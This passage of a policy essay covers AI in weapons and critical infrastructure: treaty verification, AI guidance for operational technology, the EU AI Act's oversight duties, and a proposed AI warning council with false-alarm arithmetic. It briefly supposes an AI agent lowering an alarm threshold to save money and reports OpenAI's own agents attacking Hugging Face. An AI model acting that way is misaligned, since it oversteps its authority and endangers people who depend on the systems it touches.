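Enforcement would also be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No such test exists for a drone's software, and an army could change the software after an inspection. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries could begin with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about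 their military AI research.

Løvold thinks states wanting a treaty will now have to write one elsewhere. States did this with landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but most other countries did, and many destroyed their stockpiles. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure, and countries that obeyed it might face enemies that did not.

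### Rules for AI in infrastructure

In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to understand the AI they use, consider whether they need it, test it before connecting it to live equipment, and keep people responsible for safety decisions. They also tell operators to make sure that a process can continue safely if the AI fails, and that staff can still run it by hand. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

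This guidance covers only AI, so it would not clearly have applied to any of the power or air traffic failures described earlier. The same precautions could still have helped in Ohio, where a simple independent check could have alerted operators that their alarms had stopped. The guidance is better suited to a future failure such as an AI agent lowering an alarm threshold to save money. It is voluntary, so a utility with little money can ignore it. Following it would mean paying for tests and manual drills, and sometimes turning down a product that would cut costs.

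The EU's AI Act goes further because its duties are binding. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, good training data, records of what the system did, and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and know about automation bias. The duties for critical infrastructure are now due to take effect in December 2027.

Such rules might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, although the Act excludes military systems. The Act could prevent a similar mistake in infrastructure, where a control room might accept bad advice.

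It is unclear which AI systems in critical infrastructure the Act covers. The Act applies to AI used as a "safety component", which its introduction describes as a system that protects infrastructure or people but is not needed for the infrastructure to work, such as a water pressure monitor. A company could therefore argue that an AI that runs the pumps falls outside the rules, because the water supply depends on it. Elsewhere the Act defines a safety component more broadly, to include any part whose failure endangers health or property. Regulators or courts will have to settle this.

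The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, or about 4 percent. Checking compliance and supervising the system would add further costs. These estimates predate the final law, but the costs are small compared with that of a regional blackout. They would be a greater burden for a small supplier with one product than for a large company.

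Pendleton and colleagues argue in their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that operators should act before AI becomes too expensive to remove. They want AI in critical infrastructure to meet established standards for resilience, and address their proposals to federal and state governments as well as companies. They also note that AI itself depends on infrastructure for power, water and communications. This could make recovery from a blackout harder. If a grid operator needed AI in a distant data centre to restore power, and the data centre needed that power to run, neither could restart without the other. A backup procedure that works without AI would prevent this.

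Acting early also has a cost, because utilities would pay to prevent failures that have not happened yet and might protect against the wrong ones. Manual controls and separate sensors are a safer investment than rules written for a particular kind of AI, because they help whatever causes the failure.

### Would a warning council help?

In August 2026 a former head of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, proposed a way to act on early signs of danger from AI. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) describes a weekly council where technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would write a classified assessment of what might happen, including the evidence against each possibility, for a single White House official who could order more tests or call an emergency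 response.

The proposal responds to incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. A council could help when each company knows only part of what is happening, as Turner described. If aviation had had a council, and Boeing had shared the result of the 2012 simulator test, the council might have connected that test with the Lion Air crash. A council would have been less useful to the Army in 1991, when officials already knew about the Patriot's clock error but failed to tell crews how often to restart the system.

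False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the signals point to a real danger in one week out of 100. The council recognises it 80 percent of the time, but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary weeks. Over 100 weeks, it would raise an average of 0.8 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so roughly 12 of every 13 alarms would be false.

Such a record can be acceptable if alarms are easy to check. Dietterich reports that face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. He thinks police could manage this by having a person check each match, but he doubts that an officer in a gunfight could check matches from a body camera.

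The council should therefore match its response to the chance that an alarm is real. With the invented figures above, that chance is about 7.5 percent. If a danger would do $1 billion of damage, the council could justify spending up to $75 million on a response that was sure to prevent it. That could pay for a lot of extra testing, but not for a $200 million shutdown.

The FAA had similar choices in December 2018. Grounding the MAX would have been expensive. The later grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. But the agency could first have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, set off MCAS without warning, and counted how many responded correctly. If 1 in 10 had failed, the estimated chance of a crash before the fix would have risen from 3 percent to 25 percent.

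A council also needs members who are willing to report their own employers' mistakes. According to the proposal, competing companies have already shared sensitive information through a similar CISA group, although it was hard. Secrecy might encourage members to be candid, but it would also keep warnings from a water utility that used the same software, unless somebody had the job of passing on an unclassified version. Outsiders could not tell whether the council did its work well unless it published its old assessments, including the false alarms.
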